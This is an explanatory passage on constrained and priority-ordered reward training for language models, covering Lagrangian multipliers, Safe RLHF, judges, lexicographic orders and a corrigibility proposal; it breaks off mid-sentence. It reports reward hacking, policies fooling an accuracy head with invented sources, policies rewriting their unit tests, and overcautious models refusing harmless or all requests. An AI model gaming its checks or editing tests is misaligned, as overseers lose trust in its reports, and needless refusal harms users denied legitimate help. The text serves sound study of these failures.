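Once the developers have a threshold for each head, they need a training method that brings each score to its threshold and keeps it there. Moskovitz and colleagues use a *constrained Markov decision process*. In an ordinary Markov decision process, an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects rewards along the way. For a language model, the state is the text so far, and each action adds a token. The constrained version adds more reward functions, each with a threshold that the policy must satisfy.

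Let v₀(π) be the average total reward of policy π under the main reward function, and vᵢ(π) its average under head *i*, with threshold θᵢ. The problem is then to

maximize v₀(π) subject to vᵢ(π) ≥ θᵢ for every head *i*

As written, each θᵢ is a *floor*, a minimum that developers can also use to protect a safety head. Reversing the inequality makes it a ceiling, and replacing the inequality with an equals sign makes it an exact target.

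*Lagrangian relaxation* replaces the constraints with adjustable weights. Each floor gets a *Lagrange multiplier* μᵢ, which can't be negative, and the two parts combine into

L(π, μ) = v₀(π) + Σ μᵢ (vᵢ(π) − θᵢ)

Training looks for the policy that maximizes L when the multipliers are set to minimize it. If a head is below its floor, the bracket is negative, and raising the multiplier lowers L without limit. If the head is above its floor, the bracket is positive, and L is lowest when the multiplier is 0. So L can fall without limit for a policy that violates any constraint, but its lowest value is v₀ for a policy that meets them all. The policy with the highest minimum therefore solves the original problem.

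In practice, training alternates between two updates. The policy writes responses, and PPO updates it to raise

r₀ + μ₁r₁ + … + μ_N r_N

where r₀ is the main reward and there are N heads. The thresholds drop out of this step because they are constants and don't depend on the policy. Each multiplier then moves in proportion to its head's shortfall:

μᵢ ← the larger of 0 and μᵢ + *s*(θᵢ − vᵢ)

where *s* is the step size. Suppose intent has a floor of 0.48 and *s* is 5. If the average intent score is 0.44, the multiplier rises by 0.2, and intent counts for more in the next update. If the average then climbs to 0.50, the multiplier falls by 0.1. The training signal is still a weighted sum, but the weights now follow the policy's progress.

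For an exact target, the multiplier can also be negative. Moskovitz and colleagues write it as ξ (xi) to mark the difference. When a head's average stays above its target long enough, its weight drops below zero and the policy loses reward by raising that score further.

The multipliers were unstable in this simple form, so the team used functions to limit them to between 0 and 1 for floors and between −1 and 1 for exact targets. They also set the weight on the main reward to the number of heads minus the sum of the limited multipliers. With two heads whose multipliers are 0.9 and 0.3, the main reward gets a weight of 0.8. If both multipliers fall to 0.1, its weight rises to 1.8, so training returns to the main goal once the heads have reached their thresholds.

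Two further adjustments helped. The team used very little momentum, because momentum carries part of an optimizer's previous steps forward and had kept some multipliers high after their heads had recovered. They also measured violations from the rewards actually collected rather than the value models' predictions, which were inaccurate early in training.

### Floors, ceilings and exact targets

The method still needs a main reward. Moskovitz and colleagues propose the *negative KL*, which gives each token the reward −log(π/π₀), where π is the probability the current policy assigns to it and π₀ the probability under the starting model. Its average is minus the KL divergence, so maximizing it keeps the policy as close as possible to the starting model. Without thresholds, the best policy under this reward would be the starting model itself. Following Gao and colleagues, they liken KL divergence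 to a resource that the policy uses up, so the aim is to reach the thresholds while using as little of it as possible.

This choice also means that the main reward contains no head's score, so it gives the policy no reason to push a head beyond its threshold. The team compared six methods:

| Method | What the policy optimizes | Condition on each head |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without KL | Highest weighted sum of the heads | None |
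| PPO | Highest weighted sum, with limited KL | None |
| PPO-SAT | Smallest weighted squared distance from the proxy points | None beyond the penalty for distance |
| μ-PPO | Smallest KL | Floor at the proxy point |
| All-PPO | Highest weighted sum, with limited KL | Ceiling at the proxy point |
| ξ-PPO | Smallest KL | Exact target at the proxy point |

In standard PPO, the KL penalty's weight already acts something like a Lagrange multiplier, rising when the divergence is above a target and falling when it is below. The weights on the heads, however, stay fixed.

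All-PPO is the only method with literal ceilings. Its objective rewards the policy for raising every head's score, and its constraints penalize it for raising them too far, so the two conflict near the threshold.

μ-PPO uses floors, which seems the wrong way round for a method meant to prevent excess. It relies on the KL objective to pull the policy back once the floors are met. A head can still drift past its proxy point if its score rises as a side effect of training on the other head. ξ-PPO guards against this, because a head that overshoots gets a negative weight.

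The only goal in PPO-SAT, short for constraint satisfaction, is to hit the targets. As in ordinary PPO, someone has to choose fixed weights. The penalty in its published pseudocode applies to each response separately, which causes a problem for yes-or-no heads. The intent target is 0.48, but a response can only score 1 or 0. The penalty is (1 − 0.48)² = 0.27 for a match and 0.48² = 0.23 for a miss, so it slightly favours missing. The Lagrangian methods compare the target with the average score, so a policy can meet the target by matching the intent 48% of the time.

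### Which variants worked

Each method was trained for 128,000 steps with five seeds. PPO and PPO-SAT used the best fixed weights from ten tuning runs, the same number used to find the proxy points. For PPO, these weights were 1 for intent and 0.5 for METEOR.

μ-PPO and ξ-PPO had the highest evaluation scores, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end. The gaps were modest, as the methods' average scores stayed between roughly 0.58 and 0.70 for most of training. All three constrained methods did approximately what their constraints required. All-PPO stayed below both thresholds, ξ-PPO settled on them, and μ-PPO reached or exceeded them. μ-PPO's intent score kept rising past the proxy point, which may be why it finished behind ξ-PPO.

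All-PPO did worse than the other two constrained methods, even though it comes closest to the simple idea of a ceiling. The team attributes this to its conflicting objective, which made the multipliers and scores swing widely during training. The alternating updates guarantee only that the policy and multipliers approach a solution on average over training, and only under simplifying assumptions that don't hold for a large neural network. The policy at the last step can be far from that average. ξ-PPO's METEOR multiplier also swung, but with long stable periods.

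When the team set ξ-PPO's targets 10% lower, the evaluation score rose faster at first, because the policy reached the targets early and could then reduce its KL divergence, but it levelled off below the score reached with the original targets. When they set the targets 10% higher, training gave too little weight to the KL objective and pushed the heads past the point where they were useful, which also lowered the evaluation score. The method therefore needs fairly accurate proxy points, and 10% is a small error for a threshold estimated from a fitted surface. Targets that accounted for the correlation between the heads also worked better than those found one head at a time.

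Fixed weights that work well at 128,000 training steps may cause overoptimization later. To test this, the team trained PPO and ξ-PPO for three times as long, with three seeds each. ξ-PPO performed better overall, but one of its runs became unstable after about twice the normal training time. That run's METEOR score fell below the target, and its evaluation score also fell.

The published samples suggest that a high evaluation score is weak evidence of quality. In one conversation, a doctor tells a patient with a sore throat that an examination is needed, and the patient answers "Ok, go ahead." In place of that answer, the policy trained with ξ-PPO asked about the other person's condition and whether they had a fever, which would suit the doctor better than the patient. It still had the highest evaluation score of the six samples shown, 0.70. A line from μ-PPO that began "What's wrong with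 your food?" scored 0.67. Constraints helped the policy do well on the six metrics, but people might not have preferred the result.

### Searching for the thresholds in a single run

Finding the proxy points took ten full training runs, so Moskovitz and colleagues tried adjusting the thresholds during one run. They used Nelder–Mead, a search method that needs the evaluation score at each point but no derivatives.

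With two heads, the search keeps three pairs of thresholds, which form a triangle on a plot. ξ-PPO trains the policy towards each pair in turn, and the developers measure the resulting evaluation score. The search then drops the worst pair and tries its reflection through the midpoint of the other two. Suppose the pairs of intent and METEOR thresholds are (0.42, 0.16), (0.46, 0.18) and (0.44, 0.20), and the first is the worst. The midpoint of the other two is (0.45, 0.19), so the next pair to try is (0.48, 0.22). If the new pair scores very well, the search moves further in the same direction. If it scores poorly, the triangle shrinks.

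Some pairs of thresholds are out of reach, such as a very high METEOR score with a very low intent score, so the team started the search near the untrained model's scores and gave each pair at most an eighth of the training steps. If the policy hadn't reached the thresholds by then, the search used the evaluation score at that point.

A run of this kind took 256,000 steps, a fifth of the 1.28 million in ten ordinary tuning runs, and still gave strong evaluation scores. The search found the highest point of the fitted surface in one example but stopped at a local maximum in another. It could also miss good policies, because it measured quality only when the policy reached each new pair of thresholds. In one run, it missed a region with a high evaluation score that the policy passed through on the way to the next pair.

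The team repeated the test with BLEU as a third head. They gave PPO fifteen tuning runs, and the search again did better with a third as many total training steps. However, BLEU was already one of the six metrics in the evaluation score, so both methods trained directly on part of that score. The team also warns that the range of reachable thresholds was small in the two-head experiment, so the starting triangle may already have contained a good pair by chance.

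Even the single-run search needs repeated measurements of true quality. Moskovitz and colleagues count this as a weakness of every method they tested, and suggest pausing training occasionally to collect human ratings or feedback from another AI model. They object to simply stopping training when such ratings begin to fall, because heads pass their proxy points at different times, so any single stopping point comes too late for one head or too early for another.

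### A correct average can include bad answers

A constraint on vᵢ is weaker than the cap of 0.7 in the running example, because the cap applied to every answer and the constraint applies only to the average over all of the policy's answers.

Suppose a policy maximizes the sum of accuracy and tone, as in All-PPO but without the KL limit, and its average tone must not exceed 0.7. Always giving the sound and polite answer A would score 1.3. The best policy instead gives the flattering but wrong answer B to 36% of users and the blunt answer C to the other 64%. It meets the ceiling with an average tone of exactly 0.7, and its average accuracy of about 0.65 brings its total to about 1.35.

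Adjusting the multiplier doesn't help, because the policy still maximizes a weighted sum, and no positive weights make A the winner. At a multiplier of about 0.36, B and C tie and A is just behind them. Slightly below that value, B wins and the average tone rises above the ceiling, which pushes the multiplier up until C wins. The policy may then swing between the two. Fixing the multiplier at 0.36 wouldn't help either, since a tie doesn't determine how often to give each answer. Moskovitz and colleagues note that a constrained problem, unlike an ordinary one, may have only random policies as solutions.

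Exact targets look better only because the example has three answers. If the targets are A's own scores, 0.7 for accuracy and 0.6 for tone, the only policy that meets both is the one that always gives A. Now suppose there is a fourth answer that is rude and wrong and scores 0 on both heads, and the starting model gives all four equal probability. The policy that meets both targets with the least KL divergence from the starting model gives A only 35% of the time. It gives C 47%, B 18%, and the fourth answer about half a percent.

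Capping each response separately would avoid these mixtures, but it isn't always possible. The intent head scores every line 0 or 1, so a proxy point of 0.48 can only apply to an average.

### A later test with a learned reward model

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, used the constrained method as a baseline for their own method. Their setup was closer to ordinary language-model training. The policy was Alpaca-7B, and the single head was a learned reward model with 774 million, 1.1 billion or 2.7 billion parameters. A reward model with 8 billion parameters served as the gold model.

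They first measured the head's proxy point in several unconstrained PPO runs and took the most cautious value as the threshold. The main text describes the baseline as holding the reward below this point, but according to the appendix it was ξ-PPO, which treats the threshold as an exact target. They also replaced the smooth limit on the multipliers with clipping, because it made the multipliers adapt too slowly in their shorter runs.

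The constraint kept the head's score near the threshold, as designed, but the gold score kept changing and training was unstable. Response length also varied unpredictably, more than with any other method Dai and colleagues tested. They conclude that the head's score alone may not be enough to indicate when overoptimization begins.

One reason is that many policies can share the same average score, and the head may judge some of them much less reliably than others. Dai and colleagues tested this on responses from PPO training. They called a response *supported* if every token was plausible given the data used to train the head. They compared each response with one from the starting model and checked whether the head and the gold model preferred the same one. The two agreed for 76% of supported responses and 58% of unsupported ones. In two repeats, the figures were 72% and 62%, and 75% and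 59%.

Unsupported responses became more common as training went on. A policy can therefore stay at the threshold while moving from responses the head scores fairly accurately to ones where the head is little better than chance. A proxy point measured along one training path may not apply to another path that reaches the same score.

Dai and colleagues' own method assigns a very low value to unsupported tokens and doesn't limit the score. It reached the highest gold score with all three sizes of head. They had adapted the constrained method as a baseline, so its instability may partly reflect their changes. Their experiment used only one head, so it couldn't test whether the multipliers balance several heads well. However, Li and colleagues include a Lagrangian rule in their comparison of ways to combine heads.

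## Does a floor under the important heads protect them?

A floor protects the most important head while training maximizes something else, whereas a ceiling removes the reward for pushing an easy head too far. With an accuracy floor of 0.7, for example, a policy can improve its tone only while its accuracy score stays at 0.7 or above. Developers often use floors for safety, because extra helpfulness doesn't make up for harm.

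### A learned price for harm

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) trained a language model to be as helpful as possible subject to a limit on harm. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful and a refusal is safer, so an annotator who gives a single preference label has to decide which quality counts more. Crowdworkers instead ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They also labelled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. Annotators agreed on 69.0% of helpfulness judgements and 66.5% of safety judgements, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference.

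The helpfulness rankings train a reward model. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels train a *cost model*, which gives higher scores to more harmful responses. The safety labels push the cost of unsafe responses above 0 and the cost of safe ones below it. Zero is therefore a natural threshold between safe and unsafe responses, whereas the zero point of an ordinary reward model is arbitrary.

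Ideally, every response would have a cost of 0 or less. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for every possible response, so the team settled for a condition on the average:

average cost + *d* ≤ 0

where *d* is a margin that the developers choose. This is a floor under harmlessness, written as a limit on harm. As in Moskovitz and colleagues' method, a Lagrange multiplier enforces it.

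The team trained Alpaca-7B in three rounds, collecting new labels and retraining both heads each time. From the second round, they also attacked the model to find prompts that still produced harmful answers. The share of responses that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% for the original model to 2.45% after the third round. In comparisons by human evaluators, the model's Elo rating rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. Under the standard Elo formula, the final model would beat the original in about 89% of comparisons on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness. We can't attribute all of this improvement to the constraint, because the prompts, labels and heads changed too.

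A comparison with fixed weights isolates the rule's effect better. The team trained policies on reward − ν × cost, with seven values of ν from 0.01 to 100, and GPT-4 compared their responses with the starting model's. Weights of 0.5 or less, and of 5 or more, improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still improved the model less than the learned multiplier did. A fixed weight has to suit both the start of training, when about half the responses are harmful, and the end, when few are. However, a finer search around 1 and 2 might have narrowed the gap. The constrained method also needs tuning, since someone has to choose *d*.

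### What an average floor allows

Suppose a policy maximizes tone while keeping its average accuracy at or above 0.7. Always giving the sound and polite answer A meets this floor with a tone score of 0.6. But the earlier mixture of flattering B (two times in seven) and blunt C has the same average accuracy and a higher tone score, 0.614. The policy therefore chooses the mixture, because C's extra accuracy offsets B's errors. If every response must score at least 0.7 for accuracy, the policy can't use B, so it chooses A, which has a higher tone score than C.

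| Accuracy floor | Best policy if the average must meet it | Best policy if every response must meet it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Always B | Always B |
| 0.5 | B 57%, C 43% | Always A |
| 0.7 | B 29%, C 71% | Always A |
| 0.8 | B 14%, C 86% | Always C |
| 0.9 | Always C | Always C |
| 0.95 | Impossible | Impossible |

No average floor makes the policy choose A. Raising the floor to 0.9 gets rid of the flattering answers, but only by making every answer blunt. An average floor does limit how often the policy gives B: even if more flattery raised B's tone score to 5, a policy under the 0.7 floor could give B at most two times in seven.

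The same thing happens across prompts. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call it *safety compensation* in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a model's responses to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets the constraint even though the second response is unsafe. A model can be overly cautious on some prompts and harmful on others.

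In another test, a model's average cost was already below the threshold, although nearly half its responses were unsafe. Further training with the average constraint didn't make it safer.

### Charging only for violations

Peng and colleagues' solution is to penalize a response only by the amount its cost exceeds zero. The training objective becomes

average of [reward − λ × max(cost, 0)]

minus the usual KL penalty. A very safe response now earns no credit that could offset an unsafe one, and the average penalty is zero only if every response is safe.

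In the running example, the penalty is λ times the amount by which accuracy falls short of 0.7. Answer A scores 0.6, C scores 0.3, and B scores 1.4 − 0.5λ, so A wins when λ is above 1.6. An ordinary multiplier can't make A win, because it also rewards C for accuracy above the floor.

The method uses the sign of each response's cost to sort a batch into safe and unsafe responses. It trains the policy on helpfulness alone for safe responses, and on both helpfulness and cost for unsafe ones. λ grows with the average violation until it reaches a set limit, and it never falls. If the reward can keep rising, it can eventually outweigh the capped penalty. With λ capped at 10, B would win again if its tone score passed 5.6.

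The table compares this method with *Safe RLHF*. GPT-4 judged safety on a largely different set of prompts, so the last two columns aren't directly comparable.

| Model and method | Average cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before safety training | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B, *Safe RLHF* | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B, penalty on violations | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
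| Llama 3.2 3B, before safety training | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, *Safe RLHF* | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, penalty on violations | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The Llama model trained with *Safe RLHF* clearly shows compensation. Its average cost is well below zero, yet the same cost model rates 23% of its responses unsafe. Penalizing only violations also raised the average helpfulness score, by 1.01 for Alpaca and 0.16 for Llama, while *Safe RLHF* lowered it by 0.71 and 1.20. The Llama comparison is fairer because Peng and colleagues ran both methods themselves. For Alpaca they used the published *Safe RLHF* model, which may differ in other ways.

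*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that *Safe RLHF* doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model meets even the average constraint. Suppose costs have a standard deviation of 10 and developers test 100 responses. The measured average then has a standard error of 1, so a result of −0.5 is weak evidence that the true average is below zero. For 95% confidence, the result would have to be about −1.6 or lower. The paper proposes constraints that hold with a chosen probability. This makes the average more trustworthy, but low costs on some responses can still compensate for high costs on others.

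*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes RAD as a 2026 method that constrains the distribution of costs instead of their expected value. The paper's own method trades reward against cost during text generation, without changing the model's weights.

### Judges that check every response

In *The Perfect Blend*, Xu, Helenowski and colleagues at Meta (2024) did without the multiplier. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on five kinds of task, including conversation, safety, and mathematics and code. Three reward models covered these tasks, and one of them scored conversation, instruction following, and mathematics and code. Each task also had its own set of *judges*, which decided whether a response met a requirement. Some judges were programs that checked final answers against the correct ones, ran unit tests on code, or checked instructions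 such as "answer in two paragraphs". Others were language models that checked for factual errors, unsafe content or needless refusals. A response that failed any of its task's judges counted as a violation.

The team tried three ways of using these verdicts:

- The policy-gradient version gives a violating response a reward of 0. Any other response earns the estimated probability that it beats a baseline answer, reduced if the policy has drifted far from its starting point. Subtracting the batch average then makes violating responses less likely.
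- The preference version pairs the highest-scoring valid response with the lowest-scoring violating one, and trains the policy to prefer the valid one.
- The filtering version discards violating responses and trains the policy to imitate the best one that remains.

In the running example, a judge that requires an accuracy of 0.7 would give B a reward of 0 under the policy-gradient version, no matter how flattering it was. A and C would get positive rewards, with A's higher. But hard prompts may have no valid response to learn from. The preference version then skips the prompt, and the filtering version does too unless a stored baseline answer passes the judges.

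The effect was largest for coding. The table gives the share of problems solved after 600 training steps. "No examples" means the prompt didn't include worked solutions to other problems.

| Model | MBPP, no examples | HumanEval, no examples | MBPP, four examples | HumanEval, four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 51% | 15% | 57% | 70% |
| PPO | 0.2% | 0.6% | 62% | 66% |
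| Judges, policy-gradient version | 63% | 76% | 62% | 71% |

Xu and colleagues attribute PPO's collapse to reward hacking. The PPO model could still write working code when it saw examples, so it had not lost its programming ability. The comparison with PPO doesn't isolate the effect of the judges, because PPO also used a single merged reward model for all tasks. A more direct test removed every judge from the policy-gradient version and changed nothing else. With the judges removed, the model's coding scores without examples fell sharply after 180 steps, much as they had under PPO, and its mathematics scores improved less than with judges.

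One of the team's examples shows why code needs an outside check. The task was to write a function that recognizes perfect cubes. The reward model gave 1.8 to a program that looked the number up in a long list full of mistakes, and only 0.96 to one that tried to calculate the answer. The paper labels the second program high quality, but it takes a square root instead of a cube root, so it rejects 27. Running each program on a few test cases would have exposed its errors.

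Even with a safety judge, the policy-gradient version's rate of unsafe responses to adversarial safety prompts rose from 3% to 5%, while its needless refusals on harmless prompts fell from 16% to 4%. The preference version had the lowest rate of unsafe responses, 1%, but refused 24% of the harmless prompts. The team used the safety judge only on prompts with harmful intent and the refusal judge only on other tasks. Training against refusals on ordinary prompts may have made the model more willing to answer dangerous ones.

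Xu and colleagues formally require responses to pass every judge with probability 1. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025), which describes the same framework, writes the requirement as a probability above 0. If that is taken literally, a policy could meet it with one valid response in a million. In practice, the penalty or filter applied to each response during training enforces the floor.

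### Choosing the threshold and steadying the multiplier

A floor that is too low gives no protection. In the running example, an accuracy floor of 0.2 lets the policy give B every time, because B meets it exactly. The multiplier stays at zero and the policy trains on tone alone. Even a well-chosen floor doesn't reward the policy for raising the protected head's score above it.

If the policy can't reach the floor, the multiplier λ keeps rising. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that handle images, divides the combined objective by 1 + λ to keep its scale steady. At λ = 99, helpfulness has 1% of the weight. Training would then give a policy with an impossible safety floor little incentive to do anything except refuse.

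*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) caps the multiplier to keep it from growing without limit. But the cap has to be high enough for the constraint to affect the policy. With an average accuracy floor of 0.7, B and C tie when the multiplier is about 1.57, so under any lower cap the policy would always give B.

The multiplier can oscillate even when the floor is reachable. Suppose its step size is 0.5 and the policy fully adapts between updates. While the multiplier is below 1.57, the policy gives B, accuracy is 0.5 below the floor, and the multiplier rises by 0.25. Above 1.57, the policy gives C, accuracy is 0.2 above the floor, and the multiplier falls by 0.1. If the multiplier starts at 1.5, the policy gives B, C, C, B, C, C, C over seven updates, and then the cycle repeats.

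Averaged over the cycle, the policy meets the floor exactly, choosing B at two of every seven updates. But developers release the model from a single update, and if they pick it at random, they have a two-in-seven chance of releasing a policy that flatters every user and gets every answer wrong. Real policies change more gradually than this one.

The form of the update also affects how quickly the multiplier λ responds to a violation. *Safe RLHF-V* changes the logarithm of λ by α × λ × violation, where α is the step size. With α = 0.1 and a violation of 2, λ grows by 22% in one step if it starts at 1, but by only 2% if it starts at 0.1. λ is therefore slow to rise again after a long safe period has pushed it down. *Safe RLHF-V* also estimates the violation from a moving average of past costs, which adds more delay.

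The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a remedy that Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel proposed in 2020. The ordinary multiplier adds up past violations, so it can stay high after the policy has recovered. Their version also responds to the current violation and to how fast it is changing, which reduces overshooting. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) adjusts the updates of both the policy and the multiplier so that the final policy, and not only the average over training, approaches a solution. Neither remedy would make the policy choose A in the running example, because the best policy under the average floor is still a mixture of B and C.

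### When the head under the floor is easy to fool

All these methods use the protected head's score to judge whether the policy has met the requirement. Suppose the policy learns to write a fourth answer, D, which is flattering, wrong and backed by an invented source. The accuracy head scores it 0.8, although its true accuracy is 0.2, and the tone head gives it 1.4. D passes an accuracy floor of 0.7 whether the floor applies to the average or to every response, and it beats A on tone. The multiplier then falls because the constraint appears satisfied, which removes the remaining pressure for real accuracy.

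A floor under an unreliable head does less harm if the main objective is reliable. If the policy maximizes accuracy and can only give answers that score at least 0.6 for tone, it chooses A from answers A, B and C. B easily passes the tone floor, but its accuracy is too low for the policy to choose it. If only the average tone must reach 0.6, however, the best policy again mixes B and C, choosing B about 27% of the time.

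The safety heads in these experiments make many mistakes. In *Safe RLHF*, the cost model correctly classified 95.6% of test responses as safe or unsafe in the first round, but only 84.5% in the second and 85.9% in the third. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) reports that this kind of cost model reacts too strongly to alarming keywords. It can also score a safe response as unsafe because it is slightly more harmful than another safe one. The paper trains its cost model on absolute safety labels instead. *Safe RLHF* used such labels too, but combined them with rankings that push the scores of two safe responses apart.

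Judges that check each response can also reject good answers or accept bad ones. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their mathematics judge rejects a correct answer in the wrong format. Accepting a bad answer is more dangerous. Suppose half of a policy's answers are wrong, and the judge rejects 90% of those while accepting every correct one. About 9% of the accepted answers are then wrong. If the reward model scores these higher than the correct ones, training will make them more common.

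Exact checks are harder to fool but cover less. Wang, Tian and colleagues note that a check of the final answer can't distinguish sound reasoning from a lucky guess with an invented explanation. They also describe policies that rewrite the tests meant to check their code, so a floor based on unit tests works only if the policy can't edit the test files.

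## What do strict priority orders and gates change?

Developers who set a floor have to decide how much accuracy is enough. A *lexicographic order* ranks the heads instead. The policy maximizes the top head, and a lower head counts only among options that tie on every head above it. Dictionaries order words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match.

If accuracy ranks above tone in the running example, the blunt answer C wins because its accuracy score of 0.9 is the highest. If tone ranks first, the flattering but wrong answer B wins. The sound and polite answer A loses under both orders because it isn't the best on either head.

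A priority order never compares an accuracy score with a tone score, so the heads need no common scale or zero point. Multiplying every tone score by ten doesn't change how responses rank. But even a tiny lead in accuracy outweighs any difference in tone.

### Why a priority order needs a tolerance

A learned head gives scores with many decimal places, so two responses almost never tie. Suppose two answers score 0.9000 and 0.8999 for accuracy, and the second is far more courteous. A strict priority order with accuracy first picks the first answer, although the accuracy head can't reliably tell them apart. The top head therefore decides nearly every comparison, and the result is much the same as training on that head alone.

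The top head therefore receives all the optimization pressure. Once the policy can no longer become more accurate, it can still raise its score by exploiting the head's errors, as in the overoptimization experiments with a single head. So developers should put the head that is hardest to exploit at the top.

A *tolerance* gives the lower-priority heads some influence. The rule keeps every answer whose score from the top head is within the tolerance of the highest such score, then chooses among those answers by the next head's score.

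| Tolerance on accuracy | Answers that remain | Winner on tone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | C |
| 0.1 | C | C |
| 0.2 | A and C | A |
| 0.6 | A and C | A |
| 0.7 | A, B and C | B |

An accuracy floor of 0.7 on every response also selects A. The two rules differ when the best available score changes. If the best answer to a hard question scores only 0.5, no answer meets the floor, but a tolerance of 0.2 still admits answers that score 0.3 or higher.

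This moving bar does harm when the policy can exploit the top head. Suppose the policy finds a wrong answer that scores 1.2 for accuracy. With a tolerance of 0.2, the bar rises to 1.0 and excludes both A and C, leaving only the wrong answer.

The tolerance should also reflect how noisy the head is. If its errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the scores of two equally accurate answers differ by more than 0.05 about 72% of the time, but by more than 0.2 only about 16% of the time.

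A tolerance also makes it harder to turn the order into a reward. Suppose answers A, B and C have accuracy scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and tone scores of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. With an accuracy tolerance of 0.15, B beats A on tone and C beats B on tone, but A beats C on accuracy. No single number per answer can reproduce this cycle, so the rule has to look at the whole set and keep only the answers within 0.15 of the highest accuracy.

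### How an agent learns a priority order

Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári studied lexicographic reinforcement learning in 1998. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse, Hammond and colleagues describe the 1998 algorithm as a special case of one of their own, in which the tolerance is zero. They also extend the idea to modern algorithms and prove convergence.

Their value-based algorithms learn a separate function Q for each reward. Q(*s*, *a*) estimates the total future reward from taking action *a* in state *s*. To choose an action, the agent keeps the actions whose Q-values for the top reward are within the tolerance of the best, then filters those by the next reward, and so on. It picks at random from the remaining actions. Occasionally it tries a random action instead, and it does so less often as training goes on.

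The learning step needs the same filter. In ordinary Q-learning, the update for a reward uses the value of the next action that scores highest on that reward. The lexicographic version uses the best next action among those that passed the filters for all higher-priority rewards. Without this change, the estimates for a lower-priority reward would include value from actions that the agent will never take.

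Skalse and colleagues prove that the method converges to a lexicographically optimal policy if there are finitely many states and actions, the rewards are bounded, and the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The tolerance must also be above zero but smaller than the gap between the true values of any two actions. This presumably means any two actions whose values differ, because the supplement discusses tied actions, which the condition as written would rule out. Developers usually can't know the gap in advance.

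The guarantee is weaker for larger tolerances. In the long run, the policy falls short of the lexicographic optimum by at most τ/(1 − γ) on each of the top two rewards. Here τ is the tolerance and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much each step counts relative to the one before. With τ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, small sacrifices at each step can add up to a loss of 1. The guarantee doesn't cover the third reward or any below it.

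Shrinking the tolerance over time doesn't fully solve the problem. If it shrinks faster than the value estimates settle, two tied actions may look different, and the agent then ignores the lower-priority rewards. The supplement suggests other ways to set the tolerance, such as a fixed proportion of the best score. In the running example, the best score is 0.9, so a 20% tolerance is 0.18, which narrowly excludes A. If 5 were added to every accuracy score, the tolerance would be 1.18, which would admit B.

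The policy-based algorithms build on methods such as PPO. They use Lagrange multipliers to keep the first reward close to the best level reached in training while they maximize the second. All the updates run together but at different speeds, so the policy in effect trains on a weighted sum whose weights change over time. The level to protect comes from training, whereas developers set an ordinary floor themselves.

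The condition again applies to averages. The method shrinks its tolerance towards zero, which leads to C in the running example. If developers kept the tolerance at 0.2, the policy could mix B and C, as it does under an average accuracy floor of 0.7. The value-based filter avoids this mixture because it checks each action separately.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the policy-based versions inherit the convergence guarantees of the algorithms they build on. For PPO, the proof that it converges to a global optimum assumes two-layer networks, so it doesn't cover today's language models.

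The experiments used small simulated environments. In randomly generated problems with 256 or 512 states, learning time grew more slowly than the number of rewards. The team then prioritized safety over task reward in three environments and compared the results with those of three existing methods for constrained reinforcement learning, running each algorithm ten times.

The results show how differently a priority order can turn out:

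- In a pole-balancing task with a safe region for the cart, the value-based agent earned the most reward among the safer policies. The two policy-based agents reduced the safety cost more aggressively and earned less.
- In a grid with unsafe squares, the value-based agent was the safest of all but earned no reward. The policy-based agents were about as safe as two of the constrained methods and earned the most.
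- At a busy road junction, every algorithm had about as many collisions as an agent that acts at random. The lexicographic agents still learned to reach their destination more often.

In the grid, the environment moved the agent in a random direction a tenth of the time, so any route near an unsafe square carried some risk. This may explain why the safest agent made no progress. A language model trained to put harmlessness strictly first could likewise refuse every request if refusals scored even slightly higher on harmlessness than helpful answers.

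The team describes the result at the junction as failing gracefully, because the agents improved on the second objective when the first was too difficult. This can be a drawback when the first objective is safety, since an agent that can't learn to avoid collisions may do less damage if it doesn't learn to drive across the junction either.

### Safety heads above the task

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) applies a priority order to *corrigibility*, which means that an AI system accepts correction and shutdown. In the basic one-round game, the assistant can act at once, propose an action and wait for approval, or shut itself down. If it waits, a human either approves the action or switches the assistant off. Neither the human nor the assistant sees the full state of the world.

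The proposal ranks five heads:

| Priority | Head | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting or shutting down without it |
| 2 | Switch access | 0 if the off switch is as likely to work as before, down to −1 |
| 3 | Truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, otherwise −1 |
| 4 | Low impact | 0 if the action leaves other goals as achievable as before, down to −1 |
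| 5 | Task | Usefulness, between −B and B |

Nayebi combines the scores in a weighted sum. This can act as a priority order because breaking a high-ranking rule lowers its score by at least a fixed amount, so a large enough weight makes that loss exceed anything the lower heads can add. For continuous scores, no fixed weight is large enough. For an accuracy lead of 0.0001 to outweigh a tone difference of 1.1, accuracy would need more than 11,000 times the weight of tone, and a smaller lead would need an even larger weight.

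The weights α₁ to α₅ must fall from each head to the next and satisfy three conditions:

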